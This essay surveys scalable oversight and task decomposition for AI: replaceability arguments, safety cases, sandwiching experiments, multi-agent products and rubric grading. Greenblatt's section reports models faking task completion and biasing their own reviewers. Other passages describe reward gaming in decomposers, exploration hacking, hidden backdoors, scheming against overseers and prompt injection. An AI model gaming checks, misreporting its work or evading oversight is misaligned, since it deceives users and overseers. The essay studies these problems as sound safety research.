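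His forecast is more relevant. He thinks that grading tasks nobody can yet verify may be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most research on it to be good enough to produce important training data for current models, but not to oversee much more capable ones reliably. That would put decomposition in the dangerous valley. Experiments are consistent with this, since a single layer of critique helps people find bugs now and nobody has shown that several layers keep working as models get stronger. But he offers no measurements, and a method could also be too weak to help with either capabilities or oversight.

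Guest and colleagues partly answer the worry about acceleration by arguing that so many people are deliberately trying to make AI more capable that whatever safety researchers discover by accident may add little. An interpretability researcher made the same point about research into what goes on inside models. The argument is fairly convincing for interpretability, where any gain in capability is a by-product, but less so for decomposition, where the same result serves both safety and capabilities.

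Krueger's alternative, making AI reliable at simple tasks, has this problem too. He expects it to require models that learn more from each human judgement, because there won't be enough human labour otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that companies would like that just as much. Ruling out every project that has some capabilities externality would rule out much of practical alignment research. Projects therefore have to be compared by how much they advance capabilities, and nobody has measured this for decomposition.

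### How the two arguments weaken each other

Someone who believes that companies will soon do the work anyway can't also believe that an outsider does much harm by doing it first. Suppose that a piece of research would bring a benefit B and a harm H, and that there is a chance r that a company would do the same research at about the same time. The outsider's expected effect is then

(1 − r)(B − H)

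If r is 90%, the outsider is responsible for a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. A high r makes the work less important, but it doesn't change whether the research is good or bad overall. The outsider might still do better with another project, but the reason would be wasted time rather than harm.

The formula assumes that companies would supply the benefit and the harm together, which they may not. Take made-up values of 10 for the benefit and 6 for the harm:

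| What companies would do without the outsider | Benefit they would supply anyway | Harm they would cause anyway | Outsider's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of it | 0% | 0% | +4 |
| Nearly all of it | 90% | 90% | +0.4 |
| Mostly the profitable part | 50% | 90% | +4.4 |
| Nearly all of it, but in secret | 90% | 50% | −2 |

Defenders of outside work have roughly the third case in mind. The last case is the most awkward for them, because a company that finds a better way to train on hard-to-check tasks may keep it secret for a year, whereas an academic publishes it for every company to use. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, but acknowledge that this often isn't appropriate because it would make the findings harder to criticise and build on.

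Krueger grants that replaceability can justify scalable oversight research, because somebody else will do it if safety researchers don't. But he warns that this kind of argument calls for "extreme caution" because it suddenly stops being true at certain tipping points. One person's choice can then have a large effect on what everyone else considers acceptable. He expects these tipping points to differ between kinds of research.

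*What just happened?* describes a related mistake. At the leading companies, many of the people who might have built the next chatbot if OpenAI hadn't were also alignment researchers, who were also telling themselves that somebody else would do it. Suppose five groups each go ahead because they expect the other four to. Each group is right about the others and can truthfully say that its own work changed little, but together they may have brought the result forward by years. The essay recommends that researchers choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group. In the formula, r then becomes the chance that someone outside that group would do the work, which may be much lower.

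This weakens the replaceability argument for both harmful and useful work. A researcher can't excuse harmful work by pointing to colleagues who reason the same way, and safety researchers can't all leave useful work to one another. But if the person who would otherwise do the work is on a capabilities team with no interest in safety, the correlation is weaker and r may be high.

There is some evidence that one group can't do much to hold back capabilities by keeping its ideas private. In a comment on the essay, a member of a small research group recalls a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed giving language models space to think before answering, and building software around them so that they could act as agents. The group saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities and published nothing about them, but both became standard anyway. The group got almost no credit for its restraint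 and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Nobody can say how many months its silence delayed either idea, or what would have happened if a hundred groups had done the same.

### No first safe assistant

Krueger later added to his post that capabilities weren't his main objection. He is more concerned that the case for scalable oversight is somewhat circular. People call a system safe because a safe assistant helped check it, but nobody has yet worked out how to build that assistant. In the terms of Christiano's induction, researchers have proposed a way to get from each model to the next but haven't established the base case.

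Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first assistant is trustworthy, and a 95% chance at each of five later steps that a trustworthy assistant helps produce a trustworthy successor. If an untrustworthy assistant never produces a trustworthy one, the chance that the last model is trustworthy is

0.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 39%

Perfecting all five steps would raise this only to 50%. Research on better ways of splitting tasks improves the steps, but the starting point is more doubtful.

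The argument isn't strictly circular, because in both main schemes people train the first model without useful help from an earlier one. But it relies on ordinary training from human feedback to produce a model that is trustworthy at least on easy tasks, and Krueger doesn't think anyone has shown that it does. Another critic of amplified oversight said he would care more about its details if ordinary training worked very well and its only flaw was that some tasks had become too complex to judge. He thinks ordinary training already fails, and that the extra steps only make it harder to tell whether the whole scheme will work. The recent cases of models cheating on impossible coding tasks, or falsely claiming to have finished them, support his view, because people can check that kind of work fairly easily.

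However, the first assistant may not need to be safe in every respect. A programmer who can confirm the bugs a critic reports only has to trust it not to leave any out. Tests with planted bugs, like those for CriticGPT, give evidence of this without relying on another assistant, though they would be misleading if the critic could recognise the planted bugs and was deliberately hiding others. Circularity is therefore a serious problem if early assistants might be scheming, but a milder one if they are only careless.

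Krueger himself suggests a use for assisted judgement that avoids most of the problem. Developers would have people judge a system both with and without AI help, and release it only if both judgements found it safe. Suppose people alone catch 30% of unsafe systems, and people with an assistant catch 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the two checks together catch 86%. If the assistant turns out to be treacherous and persuades its users to approve everything, the checks still catch the 30% that people catch alone. Requiring both checks also rejects more safe systems. On the hardest tasks, people alone may catch almost no unsafe systems, and their check would then offer little protection against a treacherous assistant.

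This argument, unlike the other two, applies no matter who does the research. A capabilities team that trains models through a chain of assistants has the same unproven starting point as a university lab. If Krueger is right, safety researchers would do more good by learning how to build one modest assistant that people have solid reasons to trust on tasks they can still judge themselves.

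## The case for outside researchers working on it

Krueger would like developers to agree not to build AI systems for work that people can't judge, such as running a company. In the discussion under *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a commenter replied that whether a model is smart enough to be a chief executive matters much more than whether anyone gives it the job. In the commenter's view, a model that capable is dangerous if it is deceptive or has learned to game its reward, whatever its developers meant to use it for.

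The commenter considered two ways of following Krueger's advice while models keep growing. Developers could train models only on tasks scored by real-world results, such as sales figures. The models would get steadily better at predicting and manipulating whatever the developers measure, which the commenter thought risked a catastrophe. Or developers could build large language models and never train them to act in the world, but anyone who trained such a model a little further could cause a catastrophe. The commenter preferred a norm against building systems smart enough to take over the world. If people build such systems anyway, they will probably need aligned systems that can do complicated work to help them survive.

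A commenter who sided with Krueger answered that the two norms support each other, since both depend on people being worried enough about AI and able to coordinate. Without reinforcement learning or similar training, developers might also go a long time without producing agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Another commenter pointed out that someone could easily turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, having software carry that out, and reporting the result back to it.

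Companies have since trained models heavily with reinforcement learning and now sell them as agents, so Krueger's norm has mostly failed. The norm against larger models hasn't done any better. Capable models are therefore doing complicated work that somebody needs to supervise. This is a good reason to study oversight, although it treats the size of models as fixed, when revenue from a more useful model can fund a larger one. It also doesn't show that outsiders should do the studying, which would require some reason to think that companies will leave out something important.

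### Work with no answer key

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, described the oversight work he would most like to see. He wants researchers to assume that a model is trying to get past its overseers, and to make it difficult for the model to succeed. He also wants reliable ways to detect reward hacking in models so capable that people would often miss it. Finally, he wants models to do better work in philosophy, strategy and the conceptual parts of alignment research, where people can rarely test whether an answer is right.

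Greenblatt doubts that debate or iterated amplification will work for arbitrarily powerful systems. He thinks researchers should aim at systems about as capable as people, or somewhat more so, even if they are far better in narrow areas. A researcher who replied to him shared the doubt but thought other methods, which draw on the model's own knowledge, might work for much more powerful systems.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains why a limited method might be enough. Greenblatt expects that people will eventually have to let AI systems make strategic decisions and do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. He would hand over to systems barely capable enough for the job, because they are less likely to be scheming and their work is easier for people to check. Systems no smarter than top human experts might still work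 more than 30 times as fast. If the first systems are good enough, they will make their successors wiser and better aligned, and those will do the same for theirs, so human oversight only has to work up to the handover.

This is close to Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher, and it has the same weakness. The first systems must do well at making their successors trustworthy, and people can't effectively check whether they have. They may also have to do it under time pressure. Suppose making a model more capable takes 100 days of research, and keeping it trustworthy takes another 40. A rival that skips the extra work gains 40 days each round. Greenblatt guesses that well-chosen first systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over rivals. He offers no calculation, and he says it is unclear how easily anyone could build systems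 good enough to start the process.

Companies will improve AI's general ability anyway, because customers pay for it. Its skill at conceptual work may fall behind, because that skill is hard to train without good feedback. Greenblatt therefore thinks the field underinvests, or at least did until recently, in making AI better at hard-to-check work relative to its general ability. But he doesn't want everyone to switch to this. He guesses that about a third of the risk comes from systems that scheme before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and two-thirds comes later. Because the later risk is harder to work on now, he would put perhaps 1.5 times as much effort into the earlier one.

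Another researcher disagreed with the last step, arguing that there is plenty to try on the later problem, such as building many training tasks for automated alignment researchers. The same researcher conceded that this work overlaps with ordinary capabilities research, which may make it awkward for safety researchers to do.

Greenblatt leaves open how much of this companies will solve by themselves, since they also want AI that can do their capabilities research. They will probably solve part of it. A model that can tell a promising experiment from a dull one is worth a lot to an AI company, but one that can tell whether an argument about scheming is sound is worth less, at least in the short run. Outsiders therefore have a better case for working on models that can judge such arguments.

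### Findings that companies keep to themselves

A commenter in another forum discussion suggested that companies probably don't want to publish scalable oversight research by default, because it is so useful for improving capabilities. If so, a company might solve part of the problem, and its competitors might train powerful models without the solution.

Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that a better oversight method cuts this to 4%. If one company uses the method and keeps it secret, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 41% to 37%. If the method is published and all five use it, the chance falls to 18%. Publication might also speed up all five companies, but the speedup would have to raise each company's risk from 4% to almost 9% before secrecy was the better choice.

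These numbers are made up, and they are based on the assumptions that the companies' risks are independent and that every company adopts the methods it reads about. Still, they illustrate why a public method can do much more good than a private one, even if the private one came first. An academic who publishes a method does give it to every developer, which was the earlier worry, but those developers also get the safety benefit.

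An outsider can reduce the harm by choosing what to publish. A demonstration that assistants stop finding errors in arguments beyond a certain length shows companies what not to trust, but gives them little help in training a better model. A recipe for training judges of business plans would give them more of that help. For findings in between, someone replying to the commenter suggested that a trusted intermediary could help decide which details are safe to share. That would also let companies share more with each other, if they could find an intermediary they all trusted.

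### Testing oversight with other people's models

Much of this research doesn't require anyone to train a frontier model. Ajeya Cotra described one approach in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and researchers came to call it sandwiching because the model's knowledge sits between that of two groups of people. For example, a model might know more about medicine than people hired through an online marketplace, but less than doctors. An experiment would go like this:

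1. Researchers choose a task, such as giving medical advice, that the model does badly although it seems to know enough to do it well.
2. People without medical training try to get good advice from it, using any method they like except asking a doctor.
3. Doctors judge the advice.

If the method works without doctors, it might also work on questions that no expert can answer. Cotra was looking for tasks where poor performance seemed to come mostly from misalignment, not from a lack of ability, though she acknowledged that both terms are fuzzy. A reader asked why the model had to be better than anyone at all, and suggested that the important thing was that it had information it wasn't giving people. Cotra thought that description fit advice well, but was more awkward for writing stories or solving programming puzzles.

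Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and questions about long passages they had limited time to read. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. Specialists could do these tasks, but neither the participants nor the model did them well alone. Together, they did substantially better than either had separately.

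The researchers ran the experiment mainly to show that the design was workable. They called chatting with the model a trivial baseline, and they didn't train the model or tell participants how to split the questions. But the participants beat the model, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes or combined its knowledge with their own.

People would probably do worse if the experiment were repeated today. When Xu and colleagues added non-experts to GPT-5-mini in 2026, overall accuracy rose by less than half a point, with or without splitting. As models improve, fewer experts know more than the models do, and those experts are expensive. One alternative is to use questions whose answers will be known later, such as predictions of research results, which a researcher suggested in the 2026 discussion with Greenblatt. An overseer could use a model to judge competing predictions before anyone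 runs the experiment, and the experiment would then show which prediction was right, even if no expert knew beforehand. That wouldn't cover questions in philosophy or long-term strategy, which may never get a clear answer.

Outside researchers can also try to train models to split tasks. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a *decomposer*, a model that breaks a hard task into subtasks for a weaker model. The decomposer must write its subtasks in a fixed format and keep each one within the weaker model's ability. It is rewarded when the combined answer is correct, so people don't need to demonstrate good splits, which was the expensive part of iterated amplification.

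The project investigates whether an answer built from aligned parts is itself aligned, and whether the decomposer will find ways to cheat. Cheating seems likely without further safeguards. A strong decomposer could solve the whole problem privately, then give the weaker model trivial subtasks that lead to the answer it has already chosen. The subtasks would be easy to check but would not contain the reasoning that produced the answer. Computing the reward also requires a known correct answer, so developers would have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the decomposer learns to split other tasks well. The project has led to a position paper at a 2025 workshop and a talk, but no reported experimental results. Testing its design would cost fairly little, because both models could be open ones and the tasks could come from existing exams.

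### Dividing a safety argument among researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to split up the research itself. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team starts with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and identifies the claims that the argument needs. Pfau says developers currently train models on tasks where they can verify the answers, use them on tasks where they can't, and hope this works. Testing models on fixed sets of questions can't cover every situation, and a full mathematical proof that a model never misbehaves seems infeasible. AISI is aiming for something in between, with proofs about a training method and experiments to show that real training meets the conditions of the proofs.

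For a model trained by debate, the argument needs roughly these claims:

| Claim | Who could test it, and how |
|---|---|
| Once neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, both are honest | Theorists, by proving it for a given set of rules |
| Training has actually reached that point | Learning theorists, and experimenters who build models that hold back during training |
| The model stays safe over many uses | Theorists and experimenters, by looking for a slant across many answers that each seem fine |

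The second claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some behaviour during training so that the reward never reinforces it. Its scores would level off as if it had finished learning. Researchers might detect this by making small changes to the model's weights and seeing whether its performance holds up. They might also search for inputs close to the training examples on which the model suddenly behaves badly, though that seems to need access to the model's internals.

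The third claim matters because each answer could be reasonable on its own while the answers together do harm. A research assistant might always steer its users away from one promising line of work, or arrange a large program so that it can add a backdoor later. Pfau's team is considering a requirement that, when many answers are equally good, the model's choice among them should look random to any test in a specified set. A model that met this requirement would have much less room to pursue a second aim that those tests could detect.

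People inside and outside companies can share the work on the first claim, as they did on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. Jonah Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind led that project, and one of his co-authors, Geoffrey Irving, is AISI's chief scientist.

This split, like any other, can fail because of a single false or missing claim. But it lets a mathematician contribute without a large computing budget, and a failed proof or experiment shows which part of the argument to repair. In 2025 the institute had a draft safety case, and Pfau said researchers were a long way from the guarantees about training that he wanted.

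The institute also pays other people to work on such problems through the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, fewer than 8% of the total. New partners have brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government says grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

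Only part of this money goes to oversight, and probably less to decomposition. UK AISI highlighted three projects to show the fund's range. In one, economists are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, and in another, Stanford researchers are trying to make training more predictable. The third, LawZero's Scientist AI, is the closest to decomposition. One component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language that people can read.

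### Money, access and adoption

If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. DIGIT reported that the fund would also offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. An equal split would give each project up to about £83,000 in credits, enough to rent about 57 high-end chips for a month at an assumed price of £2 per chip per hour. That is plenty for experiments on small open models but far too little to train a frontier model.

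Expert time may be harder for outside researchers to afford than chips. At the forum estimate of $2,000 for one very careful judgement, an average grant would buy roughly 300 judgements, with nothing left for other expenses. That is well short of the 1,000 in the same estimate. Outside researchers can therefore measure whether a method helps experts judge better, but they will struggle to collect enough expert judgements to train with it.

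Limited access is a separate problem. Outsiders can pay to query leading models, which is enough for sandwiching. They usually can't look inside those models or train them freely, so for a search like the one Pfau describes they may have to use open models and hope that the results carry over. Companies sometimes share more. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups studied aggregate data on how people use Claude. Such data is useful for some questions, but it doesn't show how a company rewards a model in training or which oversight methods it has already tried and dropped. An outsider may therefore spend a year on an idea that a company has already rejected.

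Nobody knows how often companies would adopt what outsiders find. OpenAI and Anthropic have both contributed to the Alignment Project, which suggests some interest, but paying for research costs a company far less than changing how it trains its main product. Companies will most readily adopt findings that make models more useful. If an oversight method only makes a model safer, and perhaps slower to train, companies would need another reason to adopt it, such as a regulator or customer insisting on it.

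### Which work suits outsiders

Researchers often ask Anthropic what they can do now that AI developers will find useful later, and Anthropic wrote its 2025 list to answer them. On oversight, Anthropic asks researchers to build the test cases it proposes, which use deliberately flawed reward signals, and to do more work on recursive oversight.

It also suggests testing whether a model trained on easy mathematics does well on difficult mathematics, and whether people can still detect honesty from the internal workings of models that have learned to give false answers. A university group could do small versions of all of these projects with open models. But Anthropic doesn't offer research support or coordination for the projects on the list, so a group that takes one on can't be sure that anyone there will use the results.

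Outside researchers are well placed to prove things about oversight protocols, run experiments with human judges, and build tests with answers that the overseers don't know. They are also well placed to report failures, because a company that sells a model has an incentive to play down flaws in its own oversight, while an outside group that finds a flaw has a strong reason to publish it. Philosophy and strategy suit outsiders too, because that research mainly requires people who can tell good work from bad, and such people aren't especially concentrated at companies.

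Outside researchers should be more careful about projects where success means raising a benchmark score. Anthropic reports that Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure and found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. If AI systems can do that kind of work, a small team will have trouble keeping up with a company that runs many of them. Somebody still has to check whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, which is harder to automate and takes little computing power.

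Outsiders are badly placed to test whether a chain of assistants can supervise a frontier model through months of training. The answer depends on whether the model learns to exploit its judges over that time, and an experiment on a small model may end long before the problem appears. A company could run that test on a model it was training anyway. Outsiders could contribute by hiding known errors in the work the assistants check and keeping the list of errors from the company until the test is over.

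## What commercial work on decomposition covers and leaves out

Since 2025, AI companies have built products that split tasks between several models, and have also split up the grading they use to test and train models. Outsiders have little reason to repeat this work if it already lets people trust a model on tasks they can't judge. But if it mainly produces better answers, companies may be leaving that oversight problem unsolved.

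### Lead models and helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. It works like this:

1. A lead model plans the research and saves its plan separately, in case the conversation grows too long for it to keep in view.
2. It creates helper models, typically three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on sources and a boundary for its part of the work.
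3. The helpers search at the same time, without talking to each other, and return short findings.
4. The lead model merges the findings and creates more helpers if something is missing.
5. Another model goes through the finished report and attaches a source to each claim.

On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task is easy to divide by company, and the single model failed because it searched one step at a time, which was too slow.

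Anthropic found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents about 15 times as many, so the group uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain therefore probably comes from doing more work, although splitting the task made it possible to do that much work in separate contexts.

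The early versions split tasks badly. When the lead model told its helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead model also assigned 50 helpers to some simple questions. Anthropic fixed much of this by adding rules to the lead model's instructions, such as using one helper and three to ten searches for a simple fact. It still considered most coding a poor fit because the parts depend on each other too much, which was also Wentworth's complaint about design teams.

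People also caught an error that the automatic tests had missed. The helpers consistently chose websites written to rank well in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Merging their findings couldn't correct this because they all had the same bias.

### Training a model to delegate

Moonshot, a Chinese company, went further and trained a model to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report, describes an *orchestrator* that decides when to create helpers and what to ask them. The helpers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learns. Its reward is

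r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating helpers, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. The orchestrator could exploit this by creating lots of helpers with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. The third rewards success at the whole task. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the third term matters by the end.

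Moonshot limits the lead model by *critical steps*, which count the lead model's steps plus those of the slowest helper at each stage. Suppose the lead model takes one step to create 20 helpers, of which 19 take ten steps each and one takes 30. That makes 31 critical steps and 221 steps in total. If the lead model splits the 30-step job evenly among three helpers, critical steps fall to 11 but the total stays at 221. The limit therefore encourages speed but does little to discourage extra work.

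On a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% and reached a given level of performance up to 4.5 times faster. Kimi's launch announcement says a swarm can have 100 helpers and make 1,500 tool calls, but gives no token count. The model card for *Kimi K2.5* suggests that most of the improvement on BrowseComp could be achieved without the swarm. A single agent scored 60.6, a single agent that cleared out old material when its context filled up scored 74.9, and the swarm scored 78.4.

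According to the report, the helpers don't learn because it is hard to tell which of them to reward. Some may do their jobs badly even when the final answer is correct, or well even when it is wrong. Keeping the helpers fixed is a sensible way to make training stable, and the method performs well, but it doesn't identify which helpers did their jobs properly, which an overseer needs to know.

### Models that call themselves

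Academic researchers have tested a more flexible kind of splitting. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of feeding it into a model. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and call other models on the pieces. The code can make thousands of these calls in a loop, then store and combine the values they return.

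Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. They give costs in dollars instead of tokens. The table shows scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no calls to other models | One layer of calls | Up to three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large programs | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
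| Research questions with 1,000 documents | 0.0 (too long to run) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| Classifying and counting entries in a long list | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| Finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

For the first two tasks, nearly all the gain came from letting the model search the text with code. Calls to other models mattered much more for the lists, which required reading and classifying almost every entry. The typical run cost less than a run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs where the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

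Extra layers didn't always help. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder, a second layer cut the score on the counting task from 48 to 26, because the model often made errors in its code and each new layer gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with two other open models, reports that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and a sharp rise in token use.

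Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on hard reasoning problems made of connected parts. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it split the problems itself, and 65.6% when the researchers gave it hints about how to split them. On the mathematics problems, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% when it chose the splits, and rose to 32.0% with the hints. So even a fairly recent model could do badly by choosing the wrong split. Someone who already understood the problems could correct that with hints, but overseers of a task that nobody understands could not.

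### Turning a verdict into points

Companies have also started splitting the judging, mainly with *rubrics*, which are lists or trees of separate grading criteria. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had models reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They worked with the papers' authors to divide each reproduction into small requirements, such as that the code implements a particular step or that a result matches the original. There are 8,316 of these requirements, about 416 per paper. Each one passes or fails, and the score for each larger part of the reproduction is a weighted average of the scores of the parts within it.

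Their best automatic judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts' verdicts. A judge that never missed a pass or awarded one wrongly would score 1. This is accurate enough for comparing models, because random mistakes across 416 verdicts mostly cancel out. But the rubrics had to be written by people who already knew how each experiment should go, and nobody can write such a detailed rubric for an experiment whose design is still in doubt.

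OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks with less definite answers. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer might gain points for telling someone to call an ambulance and lose them for recommending a dangerous dose. On criteria that several doctors had agreed on, the automatic grader matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors matched each other's, with an average F1 of 0.71. The doctors disagree quite often, so matching them this well is a low standard for a judge that a model will be trained to satisfy.

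To train on a rubric, developers turn its verdicts into a reward:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Training then favours answers that score above average, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but these scores come from a judge instead of an answer key.

A rubric for the school-start review might give five points for claims that match their sources, five for including the trials that found no effect, three for stating the size of each effect and two for giving the students' ages. A review that leaves out those trials but meets every other criterion gets 10 out of 15, and so does a review that leaves out only the effect sizes and ages. Training would reward the two equally, although the first would mislead the ministry and the second would only be inconvenient. Developers can give the important criteria more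 weight if they know in advance which ones they are.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, larger models used reference answers to write seven to 20 criteria for each question, and the researchers trained a small open model on scores based on those criteria. The best version outperformed a model trained on a judge's single overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

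HealthBench itself uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, so the model being tested can score higher by learning what earns points on rubrics. The smaller gain on the test with fixed answers is consistent with that, though the two tests differ in many other ways. Having doctors compare the answers without seeing any rubric would be a better check.

Judges don't seem to need to treat the criteria as separate tasks. In the best version from Gunjal and colleagues, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Anthropic found something similar when it graded its research reports for accuracy, citations, completeness, sources and use of tools. It tried several judges for the separate parts, but a single call covering all five was more consistent and agreed better with people. A rubric may help mostly as a reminder of what to look for, which a judge can use while seeing the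 whole.

### Work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt reported that models given long, difficult tasks and little supervision often oversell their work, hide its problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he saw this behavior most on tasks that a program can't easily check.

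In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones, so users still couldn't interrupt it. The existing tests passed because they only tested the old code. The model reported that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

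He tried many of the remedies that decomposition suggests. He made models complete a checklist before stopping, and they could stop only by writing that they had completed it. Sometimes they wrote this without completing the checklist. This is the clearest example here of a model meeting a formal criterion without doing the work, although he wasn't training the model on the checklist. He suspects that training has already rewarded work that merely looks good to a grader, but outsiders can't see how Anthropic graded the work.

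A second model as reviewer helped, and on simple tasks its reviews were mostly accurate. On harder ones it had several weaknesses:

- Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a less critical review.
- Reviewers believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.
- Runs that cheated could get better reviews than honest runs that had achieved more.

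The same problem can arise when a lead model merges its helpers' work. Greenblatt had several agents try different approaches to raising a score, then asked another model to merge them and describe how they differed. One approach was blatantly cheating. The decomposition didn't include a check for cheating, and the merging model didn't point it out, so he wasted time tuning the combined result. When he asked about cheating, the model identified the problem immediately.

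Splitting the work did help him, as agents were more likely to finish when a planning model set smaller tasks, reviewed the results and added tasks for anything missing. He also designed measures for specific problems, which resolved about 80% of one and 50% of another, but this took his own judgement. Reviewers seemed to get worse at judging a project when the system doing the work had been running its own reviews along the way, which is informal evidence of what might happen if developers trained a model against its reviewers for months.

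This is one person's experience, with no measured error rates, and he was deliberately pushing the models to their limits. He often couldn't tell whether a model was misbehaving or just not capable enough. People had told him that OpenAI's coding agent had fewer of these problems, and Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models. In a forecast that Redwood Research also published, he gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work where experts disagree and where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

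Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment research, in which Claude found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, looks much more encouraging, but the two accounts are compatible. Claude was working on failures that already had public benchmarks, so it could try a fix, measure the result and try again, and people could see whether the scores had improved without judging its arguments. The study is good evidence that models can do useful safety research once someone has found a way to measure success. It provides much less evidence about whether models can decide which failures matter, or whether a fix that works on a benchmark would work on a model that behaves well only during tests.

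### What companies have reason to build

Commercial and safety aims overlap a lot, since customers don't want research reports with missing evidence or programs that don't work. They differ in degree on four points:

| | What earns a company money | What people need in order to trust a risky system |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Good results on average | Few or no disastrous failures |
| Kind of work | Mostly work that customers or tests can check | Also work that experts struggle to judge |
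| The system | Usually honest, sometimes careless | Possibly trying to get past its overseers |
| Findings | Often worth keeping private | Open to outside testing |

The first difference can lead a company to choose the wrong reviewer even if it measures everything correctly. Suppose 1,000 changes to a program contain 50 ordinary bugs and one deliberate backdoor. One reviewer catches 48 of the bugs but misses the backdoor, while another catches 40 bugs and the backdoor. The first catches 94% of the problems and the second 80%, so a company that wants the best average will choose the first. But companies don't look only at averages. HealthBench also reports the score of a model's worst answer out of several to the same question, because one bad answer about health can do serious harm.

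Greenblatt thinks a lot depends on how companies improve hard-to-check work for their own research. If they collect better labels for research tasks that are fairly easy to verify, conceptual safety work may hardly benefit. If they find training methods that carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, that could solve most of the problem, unless the models are scheming. He expects commercial pressure to help, possibly a lot, but not to be enough.

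The products differ most from what the safety case needs on the third point. Anthropic's lead model and Moonshot's orchestrator use their helpers' reports without assuming that a helper might be working against them. Companies do have to deal with hostile outsiders, who can hide instructions in web pages that agents read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a test in which such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time, and notes that the usual tests of agents' capabilities don't measure this. Customers will pay for protection from outsiders, but they have less reason to pay for protection from a deceptive model until one causes them an obvious loss.

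Anthropic has shared lessons and example prompts from its research system, and Moonshot has released its Kimi model and the formula for its reward. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which compares such systems, found that Kimi was the only industrial system in its collection whose developer disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Outsiders still don't have enough information to repeat that training. The next version of Kimi can run 300 helpers, and Moonshot hasn't said how its training differs.

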